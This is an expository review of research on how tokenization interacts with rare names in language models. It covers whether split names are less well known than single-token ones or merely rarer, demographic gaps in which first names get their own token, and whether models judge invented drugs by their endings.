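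In a model with 57 million parameters and a BPE vocabulary of 32,000, the average log-probability was −7.72 for strings with their own token and −10.60 for those without, a gap of 2.88 nats. The typical string had about 1 chance in 2,250 with its own token and 1 in 40,000 without, which is the factor of about 17 mentioned earlier. The gap was similar with WordPiece, at 2.51 nats. It fell to about 1 nat, a factor of 2.7, in a model with 850 million parameters.

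The effect in today's much larger models is hard to predict, because the bias didn't shrink steadily with model size or training. It was smaller at 340 million parameters than at 57 million, but hardly changed between 340 and 850 million. It dropped steeply in the first 2,000 training steps, then grew slowly for the rest of the run even as the model improved, although a perfect model would have no bias. Vocabularies of 32,000 and 128,000 had similar biases, and a vocabulary of 8,000 had a weaker one. Lesci and colleagues suggest that strings near the 8,000 cutoff are more frequent, so they appear often enough in training for a model to learn them in pieces. If so, splitting does the most harm to strings that appear less often, which would include most rare names.

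The log-probability of a split string also varied much more across passages than that of a string with its own token, so the average understates how badly a model sometimes predicts a split string.

### Producing a word and knowing about it

Lesci and colleagues' figures measure how likely a model is to produce a string, not what it knows about the thing the string names. A model might be three times as likely to write "Mandelbrot" when the name is a single token and still know no more about the mathematician's work.

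If a question asks for a name ("Who coined the word fractal?"), tokenization bias could make the right answer less probable even though the model has learned the fact, so the model would seem not to know it. If the question contains the name and asks for a date or a place, the model only has to read the name, and the bias that Lesci and colleagues measured isn't direct evidence about that case. Kaplan and colleagues ran a closer test, in which splitting the names of countries lowered a model's accuracy on their capitals from 95 to 88 percent. But that model had learned the countries as single tokens and saw the split versions only in the test, so the experiment doesn't show what it would have learned from split names.

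Lesci and colleagues trained their tokenizers and most of their models on the same 6 gigabytes of English text, so even the strings just outside the vocabulary occurred in those models' training data. They found little trend with rank among the strings they studied near the cutoff, and they infer that the effect extends further. That is a reasonable guess for strings ranked somewhat lower, but less so for a name that appears only five times, which ranks much lower.

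### Larger vocabularies and the rarest words

In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, Chung and Kim (2025) found that larger vocabularies made rare words harder to predict, even though more of those words had their own token. They trained models with 85 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on the same text with BPE vocabularies from 24,000 to 196,000 entries. To compare the models fairly, they calculated the loss for each whole word by adding up the losses on its pieces.

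| Loss in nats per word, 2,500 commonest or 20,000 rarest words | 24,000 entries | 196,000 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest words | 4.07 | 3.98 |
| Rarest words | 11.18 | 13.40 |

The rarest words became about nine times less probable. The overall loss still fell slightly, because predictions improved for the 2,500 most common words, which make up about three quarters of the text. Nearly all of those words already had their own tokens in the 24,000-entry vocabulary, so the improvement didn't come from giving them tokens. In a larger model with 450 million parameters, the loss on the rarest words rose even more, from 9.69 to 12.76. With more training text, it still rose, but by less, from 10.20 to 11.79.

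Chung and Kim attribute the damage to a lack of data. When a rare word gets its own token, the model has to learn that token from the word's few occurrences, whereas it could also learn the word's former pieces from other words. Words that stay split could become harder to learn too. As the toy corpus with "walked" showed, further merges absorb pieces into longer tokens. In a large vocabulary, the remaining pieces may appear almost only in rare words, so the model has fewer examples to learn them from.

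This doesn't necessarily conflict with the estimate at the cutoff. Lesci and colleagues compared strings under a single vocabulary, so the other tokens were the same for both groups, while Chung and Kim changed the whole vocabulary. A word near the cutoff can benefit from having its own token while adding a hundred thousand other tokens makes the rarest words harder to predict.

Chung and Kim's results also complicate the comparison with the 2021 study, where larger vocabularies helped even at a fixed number of parameters. They narrowed a model with a 49,000-entry vocabulary until it had about as many parameters as the one with 24,000 entries, and its overall loss was much worse, at 3.56 against 3.18. That gap is suspiciously large, because making the rest of the model five times bigger had improved the loss by only 0.19. The narrowed model may have needed different training settings. *No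 Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) reports no significant overall link between vocabulary size and performance in one family of models, although it found one for English.

### The meaning and the grammar of rare words

The probability a model assigns to a word reflects several things the model can learn separately, such as what the word means and how it changes with grammar. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tests these separately for words that occur from once to over 512 times in a model's training text.

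The meaning test, WordSwap, starts with two sentences that use different words of similar frequency, such as "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea". Swapping the two words produces two sentences that make no sense. The model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the original sentences than to the swapped ones, so guessing scores 50 percent. InflectionSwap exchanges two forms of one word, as in "He couldn't sleeping last night". AgreementSwap tests agreement between a noun and a verb, a pronoun or a word like "these".

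If a word occurs only once in the training text, that sentence may not be informative enough for any model to learn the word's meaning. Algayres and colleagues used a large language model to check for this. They replaced the rare word in a training sentence with the invented word "blick" and asked the model which of two new sentences used "blick" correctly. They kept a pair of test sentences only if it passed every such check.

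They then trained models of the same design on collections of 10 million and 100 million English words, with four kinds of tokens. The table gives the average over the three tests, in percent.

| Tokens | Trained on 10 million words | Trained on 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 72.0 | 79.6 |
| BPE, 50,000 entries | 73.6 | 83.5 |
| BPE, 16,000 entries | 76.7 | 84.3 |
| Single characters | 81.8 | 85.7 |

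Longer tokens generally did better on WordSwap, which tests meaning, while shorter tokens did better on the two grammar tests, InflectionSwap and AgreementSwap. Averaging the three tests hides this split and makes shorter tokens appear better throughout. As words became rarer, the model that read single characters lost only a little accuracy on the grammar tests but dropped substantially on WordSwap. Algayres and colleagues suggest that a model reading characters can pick out endings such as "-ed" and "-s" whatever the rest of the word is, while a model with longer tokens can more easily learn which words occur together.

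Memorization and generalization therefore trade off here, unlike in the 2021 experiments. A model has to learn a rare word's meaning largely from the few passages that contain it, but it can learn how to form the plural from thousands of other words. Kharitonov and colleagues measured generalization by testing whether models could tell if one sentence follows from another, which doesn't depend on forming rare words. The tokenizers also differed most on rare words, which would explain why they showed no clear order on BLiMP, a grammar test that uses mostly common words.

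Shorter tokens don't help with grammar in every test. *Perturbation* (2026) examined how well a model's behaviour separates words into morphological classes without context. The AUC (the same measure as AUROC, where 0.5 is chance) was 0.995 for single-token words but only 0.681 for split words. However, single-token words tend to be common, and a model can store a common word's grammar along with the word itself, whereas for a word it has rarely seen, it needs to recognize the ending.

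The advantage of longer tokens on meaning also disappears for the rarest words. After training on 100 million words, the model with whole-word tokens did no better than chance on the meaning of words that had occurred once. It wasn't short of parameters for its vocabulary, since the embeddings for its roughly 131,000 entries alone had about 100 million. Yet the whole-word model trained on 10 million words didn't drop to chance on words it had seen once. A whole-word token has no familiar pieces that could hint at its meaning, so this model must have learned something from a single occurrence.

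Algayres and colleagues think that a model of the same size trained on more text forgets what it learned about words it saw once. The number of passes over the text might also have differed, since they stopped training when the loss on held-out text stopped falling. In either case, giving a word its own token didn't ensure that the model knew its meaning if the word was rare enough.

The test leaves out names because Algayres and colleagues kept only nouns and verbs from an English dictionary. This matters especially for WordSwap. A model that splits a rare noun such as "spectrography" can use the parts to help infer its meaning, but the parts of most surnames give no information about the people who have them.

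## Whether rare names are poorly known because they are split or because they are rare

Models usually know less about split names than about single-token ones, but splitting may not be the cause. Vocabularies favour frequent strings, so most split names are also rare. Comparing the two groups will therefore show a gap even if splitting is harmless.

Suppose a model is tested on 500 common names and 500 rare ones. It correctly answers 80 percent of questions about the common names and 20 percent of questions about the rare ones, regardless of how the tokenizer splits them.

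| | Single-token names | Split names |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 450 names, 80% right | 50 names, 80% right |
| Rare | 50 names, 20% right | 450 names, 20% right |
| All | 74% right | 26% right |

Splitting has no effect in this example, yet the overall gap between split and single-token names is 48 points. The gap disappears within each row. But researchers need to know how often each name occurs in the model's training text to sort names into the right rows. Most developers keep that text private, so most studies rely on substitutes such as page views, citations or voter rolls.

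Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, list splitting among the reasons that models fail on rare entities. They argue that splitting a rare name into many pieces keeps the model from encoding it coherently, and they cite four works in support. Two are the machine translation papers by Kudo and by Sennrich and colleagues, who proposed splitting as a remedy for rare words. A third, by Petrov and colleagues, is about unfairness between languages. In the fourth, Wang and colleagues degrade models' performance by challenging their tokenization, which can show that bad splits cause errors but not that they explain why models know little about rare people. As the survey describes them, none of the four compares split and single-token names that occur equally often.

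Badhe and colleagues themselves treat rarity as the main cause. Each training passage adjusts the model's weights a little, and the expected adjustment from a fact is proportional to its share of the text. Adjustments from more common material can then overwrite the small adjustment from a rare fact. This would happen to a rare name even if it had its own token.

### What popularity explains

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) credits two 2023 studies, by Mallen and colleagues and by Kandpal and colleagues, with showing that factual accuracy depends strongly on how popular an entity is and how much evidence about it the training text contains. Mallen and colleagues' question set, PopQA, is still a standard test.

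Newer models show the same pattern to varying degrees. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted entities into three groups by popularity, measured by the number of statements about them in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and sampled 200 from each. GPT-5.4's recall, the share of known facts it produced, was 24 percent for entities with fewer than 20 statements, 29 percent for those with 20 to 49, and 39 percent for those with 50 or more. Its precision, the share of its statements that were correct, stayed between 75 and 79 percent. Llama 4 Scout's recall varied little, from 6 to 8 percent across the groups.

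*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, July 2026) presents NameRank, the broadest recent measurement. Li and Shi asked 36 models what they knew about 4,685 people, tools, companies and other entities. Each question gave the name and a short description, such as a person's role and field. Another model judged whether the answer contained a specific, correct fact that no one could have guessed from the description. An entity's score is the share of the 36 models that passed.

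| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nobel laureates in physics, 2000–2023 | 0.98 |
| Named machine learning methods | 0.92 |
| Open-source software projects | 0.87 |
| Computer science faculty | 0.55 |
| Working researchers | 0.40 |
| Gold medalists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 0.12 |
| Listed authors of OpenAI's GPT-5 system card | 0.09 |
| Invented people and tools | 0.02 or less |

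Li and Shi conclude that models recognize names attached to things people write about, such as tools or methods, and mostly don't recognize people for their credentials. Among 603 researchers, citation measures explained only about a fifth of the variation in scores. For 258 news events from 2021 to 2023, peak Wikipedia page views explained about a third, and how long interest lasted added less than 5 percentage points.

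That leaves a lot of variation that token counts could explain, and Li and Shi don't analyze token counts. But they measure exposure only indirectly, so much of the remaining variation may still come from exposure that citations and page views miss. Splitting also doesn't easily explain some of their results. Tianshou, a software library, scored 0.78, while its creator, Jiayi Weng, scored 0.22, although "Tianshou" is an unusual string that most tokenizers probably split. Li's earlier research also found that common East Asian surnames roughly halve a researcher's chance of being recognized, yet tokenizers tend to keep short, common surnames whole. The more likely cause is that many people share these surnames, so text about one person is hard to tell apart from text about another.

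*LMEnt* (2025) links the entities in a model's training text to the passages that mention them. It found that how often a fact occurs doesn't fully explain which facts the model learns and forgets. For facts that occurred one to ten times, every relevant passage named both entities explicitly, whether or not the model later answered correctly. Something else must have made the difference, possibly when the passage appeared during training.

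*MemoReason* (2026) replaced the names in 100 documents with fictitious ones and measured how much worse a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3 Think, did on questions about the documents. The drop was no larger for documents whose original names were more frequent in the training text (correlation −0.10, confidence interval −0.25 to 0.03). This isn't evidence against the frequency account, because the model was given the documents to read, so the experiment tests how familiar names affect reading rather than recall of facts about them.

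### Counting tokens and occurrences together

The most direct comparison uses Pythia, a family of open models whose training text, the Pile, is public. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* sorted names from a standard set of news articles by number of tokens and, separately, by how often each exact name occurs in the Pile. Pythia's tokenizer splits 87 percent of these names, and the median name has three tokens. The test was again to write out each name from the hidden state of its last token.

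Frequency was the main factor, and the number of tokens mattered much less. The invented table illustrates the need for this kind of comparison, which counts occurrences in the model's actual training text. Some combinations of length and frequency had fewer than five names, so the comparison has gaps. The test also did not cover facts about the names' bearers.

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models on 14,672 facts by asking the same question under different names for the same entity. They took 15,888 alternative names from Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who types "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. Because the entity and the answer stay the same, a change in the result has to come from the name.

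In a preliminary test with the largest Pythia model, 23.7 percent of the pairs had one right answer and one wrong one. The model correctly identified Stan Coveleski as a baseball player but identified "Stan Covaleski" as an actor. It also gave the right sport for Pepillo II but the wrong one for his full name, José García Castro, so the official name doesn't always work best.

Nishida and colleagues grouped the names by type, not by token count, but the types still give some evidence about splitting. Changes in punctuation, capitals and accents did the least damage, although such changes often alter how a tokenizer cuts a name. Initialisms were especially difficult. "NYT" can be at most three tokens, one for each letter, while "The New York Times" normally takes at least four, so the harder name had fewer tokens. Longer versions of a name tended to work better than other alternatives, possibly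 because they keep some of the familiar words.

For the models with public training text, Nishida and colleagues also compared accuracy with how often the particular name appeared in that text and how often the entity appeared under any name. Both frequencies were linked to accuracy, and the entity's total often helped predict accuracy even after they accounted for the name's frequency. A model evidently applies some of what it learned under one name to another, so it doesn't keep a separate store of facts for each sequence of tokens.

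### First names and the impressions they give

Other experiments try to isolate the effect of splitting by using first names alone, such as Emily or Nichelle. These names don't refer to particular people, so the experiments measure what a model associates with a name rather than its recall of facts about a person.

An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, tested BERT on multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, where the right answer shouldn't depend on anyone's name. They put different names into the same questions and recorded how often the model chose a wrong answer containing a particular word. With "Nichelle" in the question, for example, it chose wrong answers containing "violent" 183 times out of 5,457. Each name had a list of 736 such rates, one per word.

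They chose 686 names and grouped them by race or ethnicity, gender and number of tokens, with at most 30 names per group. They then tested whether a simple program could tell from the rates alone which of two groups a name belonged to. It was almost always right, compared with about 50 percent by chance, even when the two groups matched in race and gender and differed only in the number of tokens. Groups with the same number of tokens but different races were also easy to tell apart. The pattern was weaker in two other models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, whose tokenizers split names differently. Both split "Nancy" into N + ancy, while BERT keeps it whole.

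An and Rudinger conclude that both demographics and token count influence the model. Their evidence is stronger for demographics than for token count, because they didn't match the groups on how often the names occur in text. Black women's names with one token are probably more common in text than those with three, so the groups could differ because of frequency rather than token count. Near-perfect accuracy shows that the differences are consistent, but they may still be small.

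Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, examined many more names and tried to match them on frequency. They first checked 497,583 first names, mostly from Florida's voter registrations, against the eight different tokenizers used by 12 models. Only 23,095 names (4.6 percent) are a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 are a single token in all eight.

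These counts use a loose criterion. A name qualifies if any of eight versions of it is a single token, where the versions differ in capitalization and in whether a space comes first. A name like Grace could qualify through the ordinary word "grace". Names in sentences usually start with a capital letter and follow a space, and far fewer names are single tokens in that form.

| Tokenizer | Single-token names, ordinary form | Single-token names, any of eight versions |
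|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 4,998 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,148 | 9,131 |
| GPT-5 | 6,769 | 13,575 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10,108 | 16,371 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 14,528 | 20,020 |

The zero for DeepSeek probably comes from how the test handled that tokenizer's spaces, since a modern vocabulary without " Emily" or " David" would be very strange.

Nayeem and Rafiei then looked at 7,469 names that at least 100 voters have and that belong mostly to one gender and one racial or ethnic group. The table gives the proportion of these names that are a single token in at least one tokenizer, along with odds ratios from a regression that adjusts for a name's length and its number of voters.

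| Names mostly belonging to | Single token in at least one tokenizer | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| White people | 47% | 1 (reference) |
| Asian people and Pacific Islanders | 46% | 1.55 (1.26–1.91) |
| Hispanic people | 24% | 0.47 (0.41–0.55) |
| Black people | 18% | 0.42 (0.36–0.50) |
| Women | 26% | 1 (reference) |
| Men | 50% | 3.36 (2.98–3.78) |

If a White-associated name has a 47 percent chance of being a single token, a Black-associated name with the same length and number of voters has a chance of roughly 27 percent. This comes from converting 47 percent to odds (0.47/0.53, or about 0.89), multiplying by the odds ratio of 0.42 to get 0.37, and converting back to a probability. Without adjusting for length and frequency, the figure for Black-associated names is 18 percent, so those two factors explain part of the gap but not all of it. The extremes are 12 percent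 for Black women's names and 65 percent for White men's.

Men's names probably appear in text more often than their share of voters would suggest. BPE builds tokens by frequency alone, so if voter counts were a good measure of how often names appear in a tokenizer's training text, there would be little reason for men's names to have three times the odds of women's names of being a single token. An and Rudinger cite an earlier study by Wolfe and Caliskan that found White men's names to be overrepresented in this way. The odds ratios are good evidence that tokenizers treat names unequally, but they also show that the voter roll is a poor substitute for a count of the training text.

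### Two hundred matched pairs

Nayeem and Rafiei compared how models handle single-token names and names split into several tokens. They formed 200 pairs of names, 25 for each combination of gender and one of four racial or ethnic groups. One name in each pair is a single token in Qwen, Llama and Ministral, and the other is two or three tokens in all three models. The names in a pair are similar in length, in how many voters have them, and in how strongly they are associated with their group.

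They put each name into a description of an applicant or patient that was otherwise identical and ended the prompt with "In one adjective, [name] seems". They didn't wait for the model to answer. At a middle layer, they read off the probability of each adjective on a short list and combined the probabilities into a score:

S(name) = Σ P(a | name) × w(a)

Here P(a | name) is the probability of adjective a, and w(a) is a fixed weight for how strongly it expresses the quality in question. For a fellowship application, "excellent" has a weight of 5.00, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13. If a model gave these words probabilities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05, the score would be 0.50 + 0.19 − 0.16 = 0.53. The gap for a pair is the single-token name's score minus the split name's score.

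They used half the pairs to choose the adjectives and the layer, and the other half to measure the gaps. The last column gives the same measurement at the output, where the model predicts the next word.

| What the score measures | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 3B | Average, middle layer | Average, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise (fellowship) | 0.366 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.131 | −0.027 |
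| Competence (job) | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.072 | −0.100 |
| Concern (patient) | 0.170 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.059 | −0.213 |
| Trustworthiness (loan) | 0.154 | 0.002 | −0.003 | 0.051 | 0.081 |

The average gap is positive for all four tasks and all eight demographic groups, so models seem to process the two kinds of name differently. But nearly all of the average comes from Qwen. The gaps also mostly vanish or reverse at the output, where the split names look slightly more competent on average, so these results don't show that an applicant with a split name would get a worse answer.

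Further training can also change the gaps while the tokenizer stays the same, so splitting can't be their whole cause. The base version of Qwen3 4B had almost no fellowship gap (0.002), but the version with further training had a gap of 0.326.

Nayeem and Rafiei also found that the average gaps in one half of the pairs predicted those in the other half almost perfectly. The gaps are therefore systematic and not the result of a few odd names, but they would be equally systematic if frequency were the cause. When Nayeem and Rafiei pushed the hidden states of the names in a pair in opposite directions along a "competence" or "promise" axis, the model's later choice between the two candidates shifted accordingly. This shows that the model uses the axis to make decisions, but not what put the names at different points on it.

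They acknowledge that they couldn't observe how often each name occurs in the models' training text, and they describe a name's token status as a predictor, not a proven cause. But if two names have the same number of voters and all three tokenizers keep one whole and split the other, the likely reason is that the first occurs more often in text. Choosing pairs this way therefore tends to select names that differ in exposure, even when their voter counts match closely.

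### The same person in two scripts

Writing a person's name in a different script changes the number of tokens a great deal but not the person's fame. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) collected 601 pairs of names that belong to the same person, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, with every name in both Latin letters and Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. They asked models whether the two names in a pair referred to the same person.

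With questions in Marathi, Qwen2.5 7B recognized 35.1 percent of the matching pairs in Latin letters and 8.5 percent in Devanagari. In both scripts, it rejected nearly all the pairs that didn't match. Its tokenizer splits a Devanagari name into 16.5 tokens on average and the usual Latin spelling into 5.7. Llama 3.1 averages 10.1 tokens for the Devanagari names and Gemma 2 averages 9.3.

Gopal and colleagues found a link between splitting and poor knowledge of names. They divided the pairs into four groups by how many more tokens the Devanagari names have than the Latin ones. Switching to Latin letters helped the group with the most extra tokens about 1.7 times as much as the group with the fewest. Qwen also had more trouble connecting a Devanagari name on its own to its Latin version when the name had more tokens. It succeeded for 41 percent of the names with up to 10 tokens and 17 percent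 of those with 21 or more.

But for individual names, the number of extra tokens correlated only weakly (0.15) with the benefit of Latin letters. Token counts and other surface features predicted which pairs would depend on the script barely better than chance (AUC 0.56 to 0.60), while adding the model's hidden states raised the AUC to between 0.86 and 0.96. Llama and Gemma also did worse in Devanagari in several conditions, although their tokenizers split the script into far fewer pieces than Qwen's.

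Gopal and colleagues also cut the number of tokens in the names by a third to a half, using five programs that converted them from Devanagari into Latin letters. These are the results for Qwen with questions in Marathi, on pairs kept aside for testing. Half of the pairs match, so a model that always answered "no" would score 50 percent.

| Form of the names | Tokens per name | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
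| Devanagari | 16.5 | 53.7% |
| Latin letters, converted automatically | 7.7–10.4 | 52.3–54.8% |
| Latin letters, usual spelling | 5.7 | 70.6% |

Cutting the number of tokens made no reliable difference, while the usual spelling brought a clear improvement. The converted spellings were often close to the usual ones, as in "imdira gamdhi" for Indira Gandhi, but fewer than 5 percent matched exactly. The usual spelling probably helped because it appears often in training text, while a spelling like "imdira gamdhi" almost never does. The experiment shows that fewer tokens aren't enough on their own, but it doesn't prove that token count is harmless, because the conversion also made the names unfamiliar.

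Familiarity with the script doesn't explain everything either. Qwen recognized about the same share of Indian-origin and foreign names in Devanagari (9.4 and 8.3 percent), although the Indian-origin names should appear in that script more often.

Much of Qwen's failure also came from a bias toward answering "no". When Gopal and colleagues added a fixed amount to its score for "yes", its accuracy on Devanagari pairs rose from 52.5 to 87.9 percent. The model had most of the information it needed, but its threshold for a match was too high. A simple program that only compared the spellings of the two names reached 93.3 percent, so the task doesn't require knowing who anyone is. This makes the experiment a poor test of whether splitting stops a model from learning facts about a person, such as their birthplace, though it is a good test of whether splitting stops a model from connecting two names.

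### What splitting adds for facts and for associations

Once rarity is accounted for, splitting a name seems to have little further effect on how well a model knows facts about the entity. Frequency mattered more than token count in the one comparison that counted names in the training text, and short initialisms did worse than longer names for the same entity. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with countries, forcing a split lowered accuracy on capitals by 7 points, which gives a rough idea of the size of the effect for well-known names. The effect could be larger for names that appear only a few times in the training text, because the model has had less training in combining their pieces, but none of these studies measures that.

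Splitting probably matters more when the rare name is the answer than when it is part of the question. The causal estimate at the vocabulary cutoff showed that a model is less likely to produce a string without its own token. Such a failure needn't mean that the model doesn't know the answer. Ruscio and Thompson tested models of up to 14 billion parameters on PopQA and found that in a substantial fraction of the wrong answers, the first token of the right answer was decodable from the middle layers, but another token scored higher at the end, where common tokens have an advantage. When they raised the right token's score to its usual level in successful answers, it came first in the majority of failures for most models, but most of the full answers were still wrong. A rare name usually has more pieces than a common one, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

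Models do form different associations with single-token first names than with split ones. Tokenizers split the names of Black and Hispanic people and of women more often, so any harm from splitting would fall more on these groups. But the studies that found different associations had no count of how often the names occur in the training text, and the effect reversed between the middle of the model and its output. The studies also concern people about whom there were no facts to learn. A model could associate different things with "Emilee" than with "Emily" and still be equally good at learning where a particular Emilee was born.

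To settle the question for factual knowledge, an experiment could train two models on the same text, with vocabularies that differ only in whether a chosen set of rare names have their own tokens. Both models would then be asked about the people with those names. Each name would appear equally often in both models' training, so any gap in accuracy would come from the tokens.

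## Guessing a drug's class from its ending

A model that has learned little about a rare name can still guess from the name's pieces. Such guesses work better for drug names than for most surnames because the organizations that assign drug names build information into them. Under the World Health Organization's naming system, generic drugs of the same type share an affix. For example, the names of penicillin-type antibiotics end in "-cillin", and the names of a family of cancer drugs that block enzymes involved in cell division end in "-ciclib".

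The ending of a name identifies the drug's class but gives no information about its dose, its trial results, or whether it exists, so a model that infers any of these from the ending is using a shortcut. *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models for this shortcut and checked whether the tokenizer could be the cause.

### Invented drugs with real endings

Mo and colleagues started from the American Medical Association's list of 655 drug affixes, which gives an example drug and a definition of the drug class for each one. For "-cillin" they used ampicillin. They replaced its stem with a nonce stem to make an invented drug, "dimicillin", and then replaced the ending too, to make the nonce word "dimiglimto". The nonce stems don't appear in Wikipedia or the Merriam-Webster dictionary, and Google searches for the invented drug names found no real medication. Models have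 almost certainly never seen the stem that the two invented names share, so a model that treats the names differently must be responding to the ending.

In the multiple-choice test, each model was asked "What is dimicillin?" and chose among the definition that fits the ending, the definitions of two unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". In the open-ended test, each model answered a patient's question, such as whether dimicillin is effective against a bacterial infection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each answer treated the drug as real. It agreed with human annotators on 92.3 percent of 300 answers.

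In both tests, invented drugs with real endings misled models more often than nonce words did. The larger models, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, chose the class that fits the ending more often than the 7-billion-parameter models did. This makes sense, because a model has to learn what "-cillin" means before it can apply it to the wrong name. On the open-ended questions, two models with extra medical training, Meditron3 and HuatuoGPT-o1, were the most easily misled, often treating real drugs, invented drugs and even nonce words alike.

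Mo and colleagues give detailed results for three 7-billion-parameter models: OLMo 3 Instruct, Qwen2.5 Instruct, and Meditron3, which is the same Qwen model with further medical training. They dropped two drugs with irregular names, leaving 653. Adding up the results for all 653 gives these rates.

| Model | Real drugs: chose the right class | Invented drugs: chose the class that fits the ending | Real drugs: treated as real | Invented drugs: treated as real |
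|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 43% | 23% | 55% | 39% |
| Qwen | 54% | 25% | 74% | 36% |
| Meditron3 | 63% | 33% | 86% | 71% |

Models of this size often couldn't identify a drug's class from its ending alone. They chose the matching class for only a quarter to a third of the invented drugs, and they also failed to identify the class of many real ones.

Choosing the antibiotic for "dimicillin" isn't obviously a mistake, since companies bring out new drugs every year and a pharmacist who had never heard of dimicillin might make the same choice. The problem is answering confidently without mentioning that the drug is unfamiliar. Mo and colleagues checked three models for this by counting how many of the answers that treated a name as real expressed any doubt about it.

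| Model | Invented drugs | Nonce words | Real drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.8% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Meditron3 | 33.6% | 29.0% | 41.9% |
| OLMo | 27.1% | 33.8% | 28.3% |

OLMo hedged about as often on real drugs as on invented ones, and the other two models hedged more on real drugs, so a patient couldn't use the hedging to tell which drugs exist.

Models also relied on the ending when the question had no medical context, such as "What is dimicillin?", and when Mo and colleagues attached drug endings to everyday words. For example, models tended to describe "tablecillin" as a medication.

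Asking models for a short rationale before the answer, a form of chain-of-thought prompting, made them more cautious. They rejected more of the invented drugs and nonce words, but also slightly more real drugs, so part of the gain may be a general tendency to reject names. OLMo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering, was the most cautious model on the bare questions and the everyday words. But HuatuoGPT-o1, which also reasons first, was one of the most credulous on patients' questions.

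A result for one invented name could depend on its stem, so Mo and colleagues gave each affix ten different stems and repeated the tests with OLMo and Qwen. In multiple choice, they calculated a margin for each name, the probability of the class that fits the ending minus the probability of the most likely other option. They called an affix stable if its average margin was larger than the standard deviation of its margins. For example, an affix with an average margin of 0.30 is stable if the standard deviation is 0.20, but not if it is 0.40.

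Mo and colleagues write in the main text that few affixes generalize stably, but in the appendix they describe stable generalization as widespread. The overall rates fit the main text better, since OLMo and Qwen chose the matching class for only about a quarter of the invented drugs. Affixes for cancer drugs that block one particular protein, such as PARP or KRAS, had the strongest effects. Each of these affixes covers a narrow class, so the model can infer a lot from it.

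### The ending, the stem or the whole name

A model could use the same shortcut on real drugs, where it would be harder to notice because the answers are mostly right. To measure this, Mo and colleagues compared each real drug with versions in which they replaced the stem, the ending, or both. They recorded the probability the model gave to the right class (in multiple choice) or to "yes" (when asked about treatment). Here is an example with invented probabilities.

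| | Real ending | Invented ending |
|---|---|---|
| Real stem | ampicillin: 0.90 | ampiglimto: 0.30 |
| Invented stem | dimicillin: 0.75 | dimiglimto: 0.20 |

The total signal is the difference between the real name and the fully invented one, or 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. The three scores divide this signal up:

- affix score = (real ending only − neither) ÷ total = (0.75 − 0.20) ÷ 0.70 = 0.79
- stem score = (real stem only − neither) ÷ total = (0.30 − 0.20) ÷ 0.70 = 0.14
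- holistic score = (real name − ending only − stem only + neither) ÷ total = (0.90 − 0.75 − 0.30 + 0.20) ÷ 0.70 = 0.07

The holistic score measures the gain in probability that comes only from having the correct stem and ending together. In the example, the ending adds 0.55 to the baseline and the stem adds 0.10, which would bring the probability to 0.85. The probability with the real name is 0.90, so the holistic score is 0.05.

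The scores always add up to 1, but a single score can be negative or greater than 1. OLMo's affix score for antazoline, an antihistamine, was 2.27 and its holistic score was −1.52. This means OLMo accepted invented names ending in "-azoline" more readily than antazoline itself.

Mo and colleagues averaged each score over ten sets of invented stems and endings. They classified a drug as "no signal" if its average total signal minus one standard deviation was 0.1 or less. They put each remaining drug in the category of its highest score if that score exceeded the next highest by at least 0.1, and classified the rest as mixed. Ampicillin, with scores of 0.79, 0.14 and 0.07, would be affix-dependent.

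| Category | OLMo, multiple choice | Qwen, multiple choice | Meditron3, multiple choice | OLMo, open-ended | Qwen, open-ended | Meditron3, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affix-dependent | 120 | 206 | 204 | 80 | 110 | 39 |
| Holistic | 115 | 157 | 152 | 172 | 187 | 97 |
| Stem-dependent | 11 | 9 | 9 | 34 | 60 | 23 |
| Mixed | 23 | 31 | 46 | 33 | 38 | 20 |
| No signal | 384 | 250 | 242 | 334 | 258 | 474 |

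Among the drugs that had a signal in multiple choice, 45 percent were affix-dependent for OLMo and 51 percent for Qwen. On the open-ended questions, the shares fell to 25 and 28 percent. A drug's ending is more useful for identifying its class, which the multiple-choice questions test, than for deciding whether the drug treats a given condition.

A lack of signal can mean opposite things. On multiple-choice questions, OLMo chose the right class for only 21 percent of its no-signal drugs, so it mostly didn't know them. On the open-ended questions, Meditron3 treated 83 percent of its no-signal drugs as real, but it treated nonce words as real nearly as often.

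The shortcut worked well for identifying classes. OLMo chose the right class for 74 percent of affix-dependent drugs and 76 percent of holistic ones, and Qwen did so for 80 and 79 percent. On the open-ended questions, both models recognized holistic drugs more reliably. OLMo recognized 59 percent of affix-dependent drugs and 70 percent of holistic ones, and Qwen recognized 82 and 85 percent. These questions only test whether a model treats a drug as real, so an answer full of medical errors could still count as correct.

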